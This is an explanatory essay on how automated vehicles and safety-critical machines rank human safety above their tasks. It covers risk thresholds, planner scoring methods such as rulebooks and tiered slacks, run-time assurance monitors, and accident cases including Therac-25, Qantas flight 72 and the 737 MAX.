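Parts of the decree from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr are worded just as strictly. The licensing authority may approve a car only if operating it does not endanger life and limb, and must revoke the permit if it cannot rule out such a danger. No car could pass that test if it were read literally. German lawyers generally take "danger" to mean a sufficient probability of harm, which presumably allows some risk below a threshold. A separate clause on approving routes sets a more realistic standard, that the car must not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic.

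In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a flaw in the seemingly obvious repair of letting other aims decide below a risk threshold. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can prevent it only by shooting the skier. Suppose that it is absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill a would-be murderer, and the bystander is not sure which the skier is. If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, the bystander may never shoot, because nobody is ever completely certain. If only a chance above some threshold forbids it, a problem arises when there are two skiers, each with a chance of innocence just below the threshold. The bystander may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent exceeds the threshold.

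Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extended the argument to any theory that ranks one kind of reason infinitely above another. Huemer also rejected another way of avoiding the argument, applying the priority only when death is certain, because such a priority would hardly ever affect a real decision.

The same thing happens with car journeys. Set the threshold at one death in a million and suppose that a trip carries a risk of 0.6 in a million. It passes, and so does an identical trip home. Taken together, their risk is

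1 − (1 − 0.0000006)² ≈ 0.0000012

or 1.2 in a million, and the pair fails. Neither trip has become any more dangerous.

### Per trip, per person or per fleet

One reply is to apply the threshold to each act and accept that permissible acts can add up to an impermissible total. The car may then be allowed to take a passenger on two one-way trips but not on the same journey booked as a round trip. Designers could also make a dangerous journey meet the threshold by splitting it into short legs. The total risk can also grow large, since someone who takes 500 such trips a year runs a yearly risk of about 3 in 10,000, even though each trip meets the threshold.

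Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008 by considering each person's claim separately. If two different riders take the two trips, nobody bears a risk of 1.2 in a million, so nobody has a complaint. This works less well when one rider takes both, because someone has to choose the period over which to add up the risk. With a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, a commuter would reach it after 166 trips. The car would then have to refuse a ride just as safe as the one before, and the commuter might well take a more dangerous one instead. Nobody could add up this risk for pedestrians, who are exposed to every car that passes. Considering people separately also ignores scale. If ten million people each take one trip, about six of them will die even though none exceeded the limit.

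The remaining option is to judge the policy of running the whole fleet. The test has to be a rate of harm, compared with some baseline. The probability that anyone dies would not work, because a million of these trips already carry a 45 per cent chance of at least one death, and a growing fleet would eventually fail however safe its cars were. The Ethics Commission compared automated cars with human drivers. It held that licensing is justifiable only if the automated cars do less harm, and that unavoidable residual risks do not then rule it out. The European Commission similarly defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions.

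Human driving is a low standard, since about 22,800 people died on EU roads in 2019. The EU regulation makes it stricter by requiring manufacturers to take account of competent, careful drivers and the state of the art when they set their targets. An average can also hide who bears the risk, since a fleet could be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous for cyclists.

For licensing, the fleet-wide rate is still the best of the three. Authorities can measure it, and it does not depend on how anyone divides up the trips. It needs a separate limit on the risk to any one group, and certifiers have to put numbers on both. But it does not determine what a car should do at a particular junction, so designers may still want a threshold for each manoeuvre. Risk below that threshold should keep some weight, or the car will accept a 0.9-in-a-million chance of death to save one second. Designers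 then have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, which absolute priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Commanders and crews

Germany's law treats military vehicles differently. The government's bill in the Bundestag kept a separate approval route that lets the armed forces license their own vehicles because they operate under special conditions.

Military crews accept risks that no civilian regulator would allow, and their commanders decide how large those risks may be. Under the US Army's manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19), commanders must not accept unnecessary risks, which are those that would not contribute meaningfully to the mission or would needlessly endanger lives. Many risks still count as necessary, and commanders must manage risk through every phase of an operation. The greater the risk, the more senior the officer who must accept it.

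The US Department of Defense applies the same idea to design in its safety standard MIL-STD-882E. A hazard that could kill the crew does not automatically stop a project. Engineers reduce the risk as far as they can, and the level that remains determines who must accept it for the project to go ahead. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but a serious risk needs approval from a programme executive officer, and a high risk from the service's head of acquisition. The problem of adding up risks remains in a milder form, because a manager could accept ten medium-risk hazards one at a time without anyone senior having accepted the total.

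Commanders can also change the ranking during a campaign. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, it initially kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many of the air defences. In April its pilots mistook a refugee convoy near Djakovica for military vehicles and bombed it. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, later told the PBS programme *Frontline* that he let forward air controllers go down to 5,000 feet and strike aircraft to 8,000 so that they could identify their targets. This change put the crews at greater risk in order to reduce the danger to civilians.

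An automated aircraft built for such a force would need to let commanders change its minimum altitude. Its designers would also have to decide whether commanders may raise the limit on g-force.

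## Writing the priority into the planning software

Several times a second, a driverless car's planning software generates many possible plans, scores them, and sends the start of the best one to the steering and brakes. To put people's safety before the task, designers have to build that priority into the scoring. The four main ways to do this can lead to different plans from the same estimates of risk.

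### Three plans and four methods

Suppose a car comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a narrow road. Plan A is to overtake at once, which causes no delay and carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Plan B is to wait 60 seconds for a clear view, which cuts the risk to 1 in 10 million. Plan C is to turn back and go another way, which takes an extra hour and carries a risk of 0.9 in 10 million. If delay costs $30 an hour, B's delay costs 50 cents and C's costs $30.

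In the table, p(z) is the probability that plan z kills someone and c(z) is the cost of its delay.

| Method | What the planner minimises | Which plans it may consider | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | c(z) + w·p(z) | All | B, if w is between about $0.56 million and $2.95 billion |
| Hard constraint | c(z) | Those with p(z) = 0 | None |
| Probability limit | c(z) | Those with p(z) ≤ 1 in 10 million | B |
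| Lexicographic order | p(z), then c(z) to break ties | All | C |

The weight w in the weighted sum is a price on a life. B costs 50 cents more than A and reduces the risk by 9 in 10 million, so it is worth choosing over A if w is above about $0.56 million. C costs another $29.50 and reduces the risk by only 1 in 100 million more, so it is worth choosing over B only if w is above about $2.95 billion. US government agencies generally use a little over $10 million when they assess safety rules, which makes B the best choice. But at $10 million a life, B's extra safety is worth only $9, so the car would overtake at once if a minute's delay cost more than $9.

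A hard constraint has the form g(z) ≤ 0, where g measures how far a plan goes past some limit. A limit of zero risk of death rules out all three plans. Designers therefore tend to apply hard constraints to things the planner can calculate, such as the distance to a pedestrian's predicted position. Some plans then satisfy the constraint, but it does not account for the chance that the prediction is wrong.

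The probability limit rules out A, and the planner then chooses B over C because it causes less delay. But the choice is sensitive to the exact limit. At 0.95 in 10 million, only C passes and the rider loses an hour, and below 0.9 in 10 million, none of the three passes. Permitted risks also add up within a trip, as they do over repeated trips. A planner that looks three seconds ahead and uses its full allowance each time could build up a risk of 2 in 100,000 over a ten-minute ride.

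The lexicographic order ranks C first because 0.9 is less than 1. No car's risk estimates are precise enough to show that such a small difference is real, so errors in the estimates would often determine the choice under a strict order.

### Rulebooks

A real car has many more aims than these two. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy organised them as rules. A rule is a function that scores each possible outcome, giving zero if the outcome complies and a higher number the worse the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down lowers the score even when the car can't avoid a collision.

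A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. One rule can outrank another, as collision avoidance outranks the correct use of turn signals in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). Two rules can also have equal rank, or the designers can leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

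In other words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that this includes two of the four methods as special cases. Ranking all the rules equally corresponds to a weighted sum, and ranking them in a single line gives a lexicographic order.

Leaving rules unranked produces a partial order, in which some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle closely and stay in its lane, or cross the lane line and leave more room. If the developers haven't ranked lane-keeping against clearance, the rulebook does not determine which path is better. Both are better than stopping behind the obstacle, because the rule against getting blocked outranks the other two. The developers then add priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations,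 not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

One of their tests supports this. They fed a planner data indicating that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was moving too fast to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and a slower impact. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the impact was faster. That ranking protects the company from blame but puts the people in the car at greater risk, which is hard to reconcile with the German rule that human life ranks highest.

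nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

Their illustrative ranking for a robotaxi puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) also separates safety-critical rules from passenger comfort, which includes the smoothness of the ride. A shuttle whose passengers stand or ride unbelted needs a braking rule in its top group too, since a sudden stop can injure them. *ScenicRules* also allows priorities to change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above some road rules, which makes sense because a delay could kill the patient inside.

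### Computing a strict order

The most direct way to follow a strict order is to solve one problem for each rule. The planner finds the lowest achievable violation of the top rule, r₁*, and then works downwards:

minimise r₁(z)
minimise r₂(z), subject to r₁(z) = r₁*
minimise r₃(z), subject to r₁(z) = r₁* and r₂(z) = r₂*

and so on, ending with the cost to the task. This sequential method is slow, and tiny differences can decide the result. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two plans that violate the top two rules by (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict order prefers the first plan, which is 0.001 better on the top rule and 98 worse on the next.

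They avoid this by sorting violations into bands. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as "never collide" or "eventually make progress", and it gives a number for how far a plan falls short of each one. The planner replaces that number with the number of its band and combines the bands into a single score. In a small example with three requirements, the score is

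s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

Each path is scored 0 or 1 for collision, 0 to 6 for progress and 0 to 3 for lane-keeping, with higher scores being worse. After weighting, the worst possible progress and lane-keeping scores add up to 27, so together they can never outweigh a collision. Five possible paths around a broken-down vehicle have total scores of 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, and only the path scoring 48 involves a collision.

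This weighted sum reproduces a strict order of the bands exactly, which is possible because each requirement has only a few values. But the edges of the bands act as thresholds. In the three-plan example, if one band covered every risk up to 1 in 10 million, B and C would be equal on safety, and the software would choose B for its shorter delay. If the band ended at 0.95 in 10 million instead, the software would choose C.

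Halder and colleagues tested the method in 1,750 simulated scenarios with 12 requirements. Collision avoidance ranked second, after the vehicle's own speed and steering limits, and keeping to the schedule ranked last. Planning took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the sequential method. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2-second steps in which the simulated car moved.

The sequential method found no plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, probably more because of how the researchers ran it than because of strict ordering. Their solver drew random plans and discarded any that failed to match the best result on a higher-priority requirement, which may often have left none. When both methods found a plan, the quality was nearly identical.

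More seriously, the test had only one band for collisions, so a crash at walking pace scored the same as one at full speed. If a crash were unavoidable, braking would not improve the planner's score on the collision requirement. Halder and colleagues note that other bands are possible, and several bands for impact speed would help.

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, instead change the weights during the search, a technique they call parametric scalarisation. Their planner minimises

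F(z, k) = r₁(z) + w₂(k)·r₂(z) + w₃(k)·r₃(z) + …

where k counts the rounds of the search. The weights shrink towards zero as k grows, and lower-ranked rules lose weight faster. For any two plans, the sum eventually puts them in the right order. No fixed weights can do this for every pair. A price of $3 billion a life is enough to make the car choose C over B, but if C were safer by only 1 in a billion, the price would have to be about $30 billion.

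Starting with all the rules in the sum also helps the planner avoid dead ends. The sequential method ignores lower rules while it works on higher ones, so it can settle on a plan that satisfies the top rule but leaves no good way to satisfy the rest. But the weights must shrink slowly. In a simple mathematical test with 10,000 starting points, the slowest schedule reached the best answer from every point, while the fastest did so from 2.5 per cent.

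In 150 ordinary driving scenarios, the new planner and the sequential one tied in 117. Penlington and colleagues then built 15 versions of a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam ahead. The sequential planner stayed in the queue every time. The new one changed lane in 14 versions, and its result ranked higher in 13. But its average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038 over all 15 versions, compared with 0.00006 for the sequential planner. Both violations are small, but a strict ranking of the averages would put the sequential planner first.

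### Tiers of slack

Many planners use model predictive control, in which the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at TORC Robotics built a ranking of rules into such a planner, which they describe in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their planner makes a new three-second plan ten times a second.

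Their planner uses slack variables, which measure how far a plan breaks a rule. At each step of the plan, every rule i in tier j must satisfy

gᵢ(z) ≤ sⱼ, with sⱼ ≥ 0

and the planner minimises

c(z) + ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² + ρ₃s₃² + ρ₄s₄²

with the slack terms added up over all the steps. The four tiers are safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency, and their weights ρ are 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. Even collision avoidance is a soft rule here, so a large enough benefit lower down could in principle outweigh it. The planner broke its collision rule on 2.5 per cent of steps. That does not mean it crashed that often, because the rule includes a three-metre buffer.

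The tiers helped. In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, the planner complied with safety and traffic rules 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human drivers. Giving all four tiers equal weights widened the gap from 0.04 percentage points to 0.91. Raising every weight to 100 million widened it to 1.03, so the benefit came from the differences between the weights, not their size. The planner was worse than the human drivers at staying on the drivable surface (97.9 per cent compared with 100).

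The median planning time was 28 milliseconds, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in that time. When the solver was set to stop after 90 milliseconds and return its best attempt so far, the longest time fell to 104 milliseconds. About 12 per cent of plans reached the limit. These times come from a workstation, and a car's onboard computer might be slower.

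The planner's only hard limits were on speed, steering and acceleration, including a braking limit of 5 m/s². From 50 km/h, it would need 19 metres to stop, compared with 12 under full braking, whoever was in front of it. A hard limit can therefore override the ranking set at a higher level of the software.

### When fixed weights are enough

The same group then studied when a weighted sum gives the same answer as a strict order. The result depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose that each metre by which a car breaks a clearance rule benefits the lower aims by λ. With a linear penalty, breaking the rule by s metres costs ws, so the planner gains nothing from it once w exceeds λ. With a squared penalty, the planner minimises

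ws² − λs

and the minimum is at s = λ/2w. This is never zero, however large w is. If λ is 10 and w is 1,000, the car passes 5 millimetres too close. That hardly matters for clearance, but it means that a squared penalty cannot reproduce a strict order exactly when the lower aims push against a higher rule.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves both results for convex problems, roughly those in which any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. Driving as a whole isn't convex, because a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle, so the paper's planner solves a simplified convex version at each step. The paper also shows how to calculate which weights work for linear penalties.

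Engineers usually set each tier's weight many times higher than the next, for example 1,000, 100 and 10. The researchers could calculate suitable weights for 11 types of scenario, and in nine of them the weights were nearly equal or about 2:1:1. A larger gap can be harmful if it leaves the lower tiers too weak to outweigh the task. In two types of scenario, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, but the usual setting was 10.

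Suitable weights also become invalid almost immediately. In one episode sampled every 0.1 seconds, the researchers found valid weights at 83 of 144 moments, and only nine of those sets were still valid at the next moment. No set lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. They therefore suggest using a weighted sum with a monitor that switches to the sequential method when the weights no longer seem valid. Their monitor detected only 55 per cent of the cases where the weights had become invalid. The weighted sum took a median of 1.14 seconds per plan, the monitored version 6.10 and the sequential method 10.85, all far longer than the 0.1 seconds available.

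Strict ordering protected the top tier in their simulations. An older planner without tiers let the car overlap another vehicle in seven of 16 scenarios, and the sequential method eliminated the overlap in six of those. However, violations of the comfort rules rose by a median of 596 per cent. Some of that increase is acceptable to avoid crashes, but if passengers are standing or unbelted, some of the violations could be injuries that the planner counts as discomfort.

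### When no plan is allowed

A solver with hard constraints searches only among the plans that meet all of them. If there are none, it returns an error instead of a plan. The car's next command is the first step of the plan, so without a plan there is no new command to send. Unless the designers have provided a fallback, the brakes and steering may keep following the last command.

This can happen in an emergency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so if swerving is impossible, every plan breaks a hard constraint against collisions. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 21 km/h, which the pedestrian would be much more likely to survive, but the constraint rules out full braking as well as not braking at all. Soft constraints and strict orders avoid the problem because they always rank the available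 plans, however bad. Censi and colleagues used "no concept of infeasibility" for this reason.

Hard constraints can also be impossible to satisfy for trivial reasons. If a car is doing 52 km/h when the limit drops to 50, no plan can obey the new limit at the plan's first instant. Hajieghrary and colleagues ran into a similar problem and solved it by capping the speed only at values the car could reach from its current speed.

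Hard constraints work best on the machine's own commands. A fighter can always turn less sharply and an insulin pump can always deliver less, so a limit on g-force or on a single dose, on its own, always leaves some command available. A minimum distance from other people may be impossible to keep, because other people can move. Limits can also conflict, for example if a fighter has to exceed its g-limit to avoid the ground.

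Halder and colleagues place their planner in a series of fallbacks. The software first looks for a plan that meets every requirement, then tries to repair one that doesn't, and finally looks for the plan with the least serious violation. A remote operator or an automated checker should approve that last plan. If it is rejected, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This works only if such a manoeuvre exists, and none does in the case of the pedestrian at 10 metres.

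The tiered planner at TORC also needed a fallback, even though its safety rules were soft. Its solver failed on 163 of 28,131 attempts (0.58 per cent). When it failed, the car braked gently, which would be the wrong response if someone were standing just ahead.

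## Separating protection from the task and deciding who can overrule it

Planning software that ranks safety first may still fail to protect occupants if it has a bug, runs out of time or receives false data. Engineers therefore often add a separate, simple monitor that can overrule the planner. They also have to decide whether a person can overrule the monitor.

### Why a small monitor is easier to check

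Testing alone cannot show that a complex controller is safe enough to carry passengers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the standard in commercial aviation, which counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting that standard, testers would have to fly for

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

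without a single such failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and a change to the software could restart the count.

A monitor has a much narrower job than a planner. When a car is heading for a wall, its planner may account for traffic, comfort and the schedule, but the monitor only has to check that the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the current speed and a is the deceleration the car can rely on. Engineers can examine that rule for every possible speed and distance. The rule doesn't depend on how the planner works, so they don't have to check it again when the planner is updated.

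The rule tests whether the car can still stop, which is stricter than testing whether it has hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet, though no command can prevent the crash. They define a safe set as the conditions in which the system can stay indefinitely without breaking its limits. The monitor has to act before the car leaves that set.

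### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance puts such a monitor between the controller and the machine. The classic version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a working system without endangering it. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in this form:

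u_act = u_des if φ₁(x) is in C_S
u_act = u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the main controller's command, and φ₁(x) is the state the system would reach one step later if it carried out that command. C_S is the safe set, u_b is the command from a backup controller, and u_act is the command that reaches the machine.

Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 10 metres a second towards an obstacle 18 metres ahead, and its main controller commands it to keep going. A monitor checks the command every tenth of a second and can switch to a backup controller, which brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 16.7 metres to stop the shuttle. At the first check, the monitor allows the command because the shuttle will still be 17 metres away at the next check and able to stop. At the second check, continuing would leave only 16 metres, so the monitor switches to the backup, and the shuttle stops about 30 centimetres short of the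 obstacle. Real systems switch earlier because sensors are imprecise and brakes take time to act.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. In an unlatched design, it regains control as soon as the switching condition clears. If it keeps driving at the obstacle, the system may switch rapidly between driving and braking, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. A latched design leaves the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition, such as a human operator's approval. Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A safety filter avoids much of the jolting by adjusting the main controller's command instead of replacing it.

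The backup controller does not always need to be checked as thoroughly as the monitor, although some engineers want it to be. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that simulates each escape path the backup proposes and stores the last one that passed. If the backup fails to find a new path, the system follows the stored one. Even a neural network can serve as the backup in this design. The safety guarantee depends heavily on the simulation, and it fails if the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones.

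ASTM first published its aviation standard for this architecture, F3269, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from the title. It treats run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers establish that software is safe before it flies. The protective components must still meet the level of assurance a safety assessment requires, so ASTM has moved the burden of proof from the complex part to the simple one.

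An aircraft may need several backups, and they can conflict. If it is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, climbing may take it over the boundary. One solution is to deal with the most critical danger first, which requires designers to build a ranking of dangers into the switch as well as the planner.

Designers can also use several layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation. A filter keeps the aircraft from hitting the lead aircraft or leaving the test area. The aircraft's own safety trips disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft goes outside a restricted range of flight conditions, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

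### The older railway pattern

Railways separated driving from protection long before the term run-time assurance existed. When London's Victoria line opened in 1968, automatic equipment drove the trains between stations. A separate safety unit picked up coded electrical pulses from the rails and applied the emergency brake if the pulses stopped.

Modern metros keep this division. Automatic train operation starts the train, controls its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed from which the train can stop before the next danger point, and brakes if the train exceeds it. The driving equipment keeps some margin below that speed to avoid needless emergency stops. Suppliers normally build the protection to the highest of four safety integrity levels, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. They can build the driving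 equipment to a lower level because the protection limits the harm a driving fault can cause.

A separate channel can still fail if it receives false information. In June 2009, a track circuit, which detects trains electrically, failed to register a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington, DC. The protection system treated the track as clear, and the next train ran into the stopped one, killing nine people.

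### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows what can happen when designers remove the separate channel. It treated patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into place, and the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at it. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly.

Models before the Therac-25 had hardware interlocks, which were physical switches and circuits that blocked the beam unless everything was in position. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that software made those models more convenient to operate. The Therac-25 dropped many of the interlocks and relied almost entirely on software for safety.

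Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into use in the US and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machines massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died. Feitelson, a computer scientist who lectures on the case, traces the overdoses to race conditions, bugs in which the result depends on the timing of different processes.

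In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because the machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", but the operator was used to harmless faults and pressed a key to continue, which fired the beam again. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and died five months later. A different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened once every 256 passes.

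A physicist later found the Tyler bug in the software of the older Therac-20 too. On that machine the bug blew fuses but overdosed nobody, because independent circuits shut off the beam.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had trusted its software too much. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the company left the software out of its first safety analysis and looked only at the hardware when problems began. After one early accident, the company blamed a turntable switch, modified it and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how the company developed and checked the software is incomplete.

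The eventual repairs restored an independent channel. They included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit measures the radiation itself, so it doesn't need to identify the cause.

Coding errors like these cause relatively few computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner write that most come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions nobody considered. A separate channel helps against those mistakes only if its designers work from different requirements. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that even where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

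### Hard limits and soft limits

On airliners with electronic controls, flight envelope protection keeps the aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Airbus generally makes these limits hard. The computers normally stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps up, or stalling, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing uses soft limits on its 777 and 787. The controls become heavier near a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing hard enough. The pilot can also disconnect the primary flight computers with a switch.

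With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. The limit also protects passengers when the pilot is startled or disoriented.

The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell from 41,000 feet to below 10,000. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed to meet in service. The manoeuvre bent the wings, but the aircraft landed safely. A hard 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, although a hard limit on banking would probably have prevented the roll that caused the dive.

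Pilots lose control of sound aircraft much more often than they need to pull 5 g, so hard limits probably prevent more accidents as long as the computers have correct data. If the data is wrong, a hard limit can leave the pilot unable to intervene.

### Qantas flight 72

That happened on the Qantas A330 in 2008. One sensor unit reported an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. The computers averaged the false reading with a correct one and got 26 degrees, an angle at which the wing would have been stalling. The ATSB found that two functions then lowered the nose together. Stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces at the tail, by 4 degrees, and a function that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed moved them another 6.

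The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g, and the aircraft lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. A soft limit might have let the captain shorten both dives. It would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because a pilot needs time to react and the first dive began without warning.

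For redundancy, the A330 had three primary computers that could take over from one another, each with two channels that compared their results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same flaw. When the channels briefly disagreed during the first dive, other computers took over, but they later responded to the same kind of false data in the same way.

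If the computers had used the middle of the three readings, as they did for most other data, they would have ignored the spike. Airbus had a good reason for averaging the first two instead. The second and third sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage, and if the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong, which would make the middle reading wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

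The crew could have prevented the first dive by switching off the faulty unit's air data. They had two minutes to do it, but no message or procedure told them to. Airbus then issued a procedure. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the data after 28 seconds, which removed the danger of a dive.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to improve handling at high angles of attack when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half its available travel, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.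 Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on a Lion Air 737 MAX read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading. All 157 people aboard died (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

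Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Another problem was Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and did not fit Boeing's classification of the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

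The same aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight, from Bali to Jakarta. Both crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. Boeing had reasoned that pilots could counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column. In a simulator test after the crash, the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

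The pilots on the earlier flight survived because they stopped it another way, using two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. But the captain's written report didn't mention the switches or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight, so the next crew did not benefit from what the earlier pilots had learned.

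The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The switches could stop MCAS but left the crew without a workable way to undo what it had done.

### Automatic ejection

The F-35B fighter can eject its pilot without the pilot's command. When it lands vertically, a fan behind the cockpit holds up the front and the engine exhaust holds up the back. If the fan fails in a hover, the nose can drop too quickly for the pilot to recognise the failure and pull the ejection handle in time, so the seat fires automatically. The Soviet Yak-38, an earlier vertical-landing jet, had a similar system.

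If the automatic ejection system fired by mistake, it would destroy an aircraft worth about $100 million and could kill someone on the ground. It could also injure the pilot, because an ejection seat accelerates upwards at well over 10 g and can fracture the spine. The designers limited this risk by arming the system only when the aircraft is configured for vertical flight.

Pilots can also eject unnecessarily. In September 2023, an F-35B pilot ejected over South Carolina, and the empty aircraft flew on for 11 minutes. A Marine Corps investigation found that the pilot had initiated the ejection and that the aircraft was still flyable.

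Denying the pilot a veto over automatic ejection is reasonable because there would be no time to use it. That argument does not apply to MCAS, because the Lion Air pilots struggled with it for several minutes, long enough to disconnect it if they had known what it was.

### Rules for a protective channel

A protective channel should share as little as possible with the controller it monitors, including specification, sensors and computer. The Therac-20's circuits were independent in this sense, but the A330's paired channels were not. Complete independence is rarely possible. For example, a train's driving equipment and its protection both need data on the next train's position.

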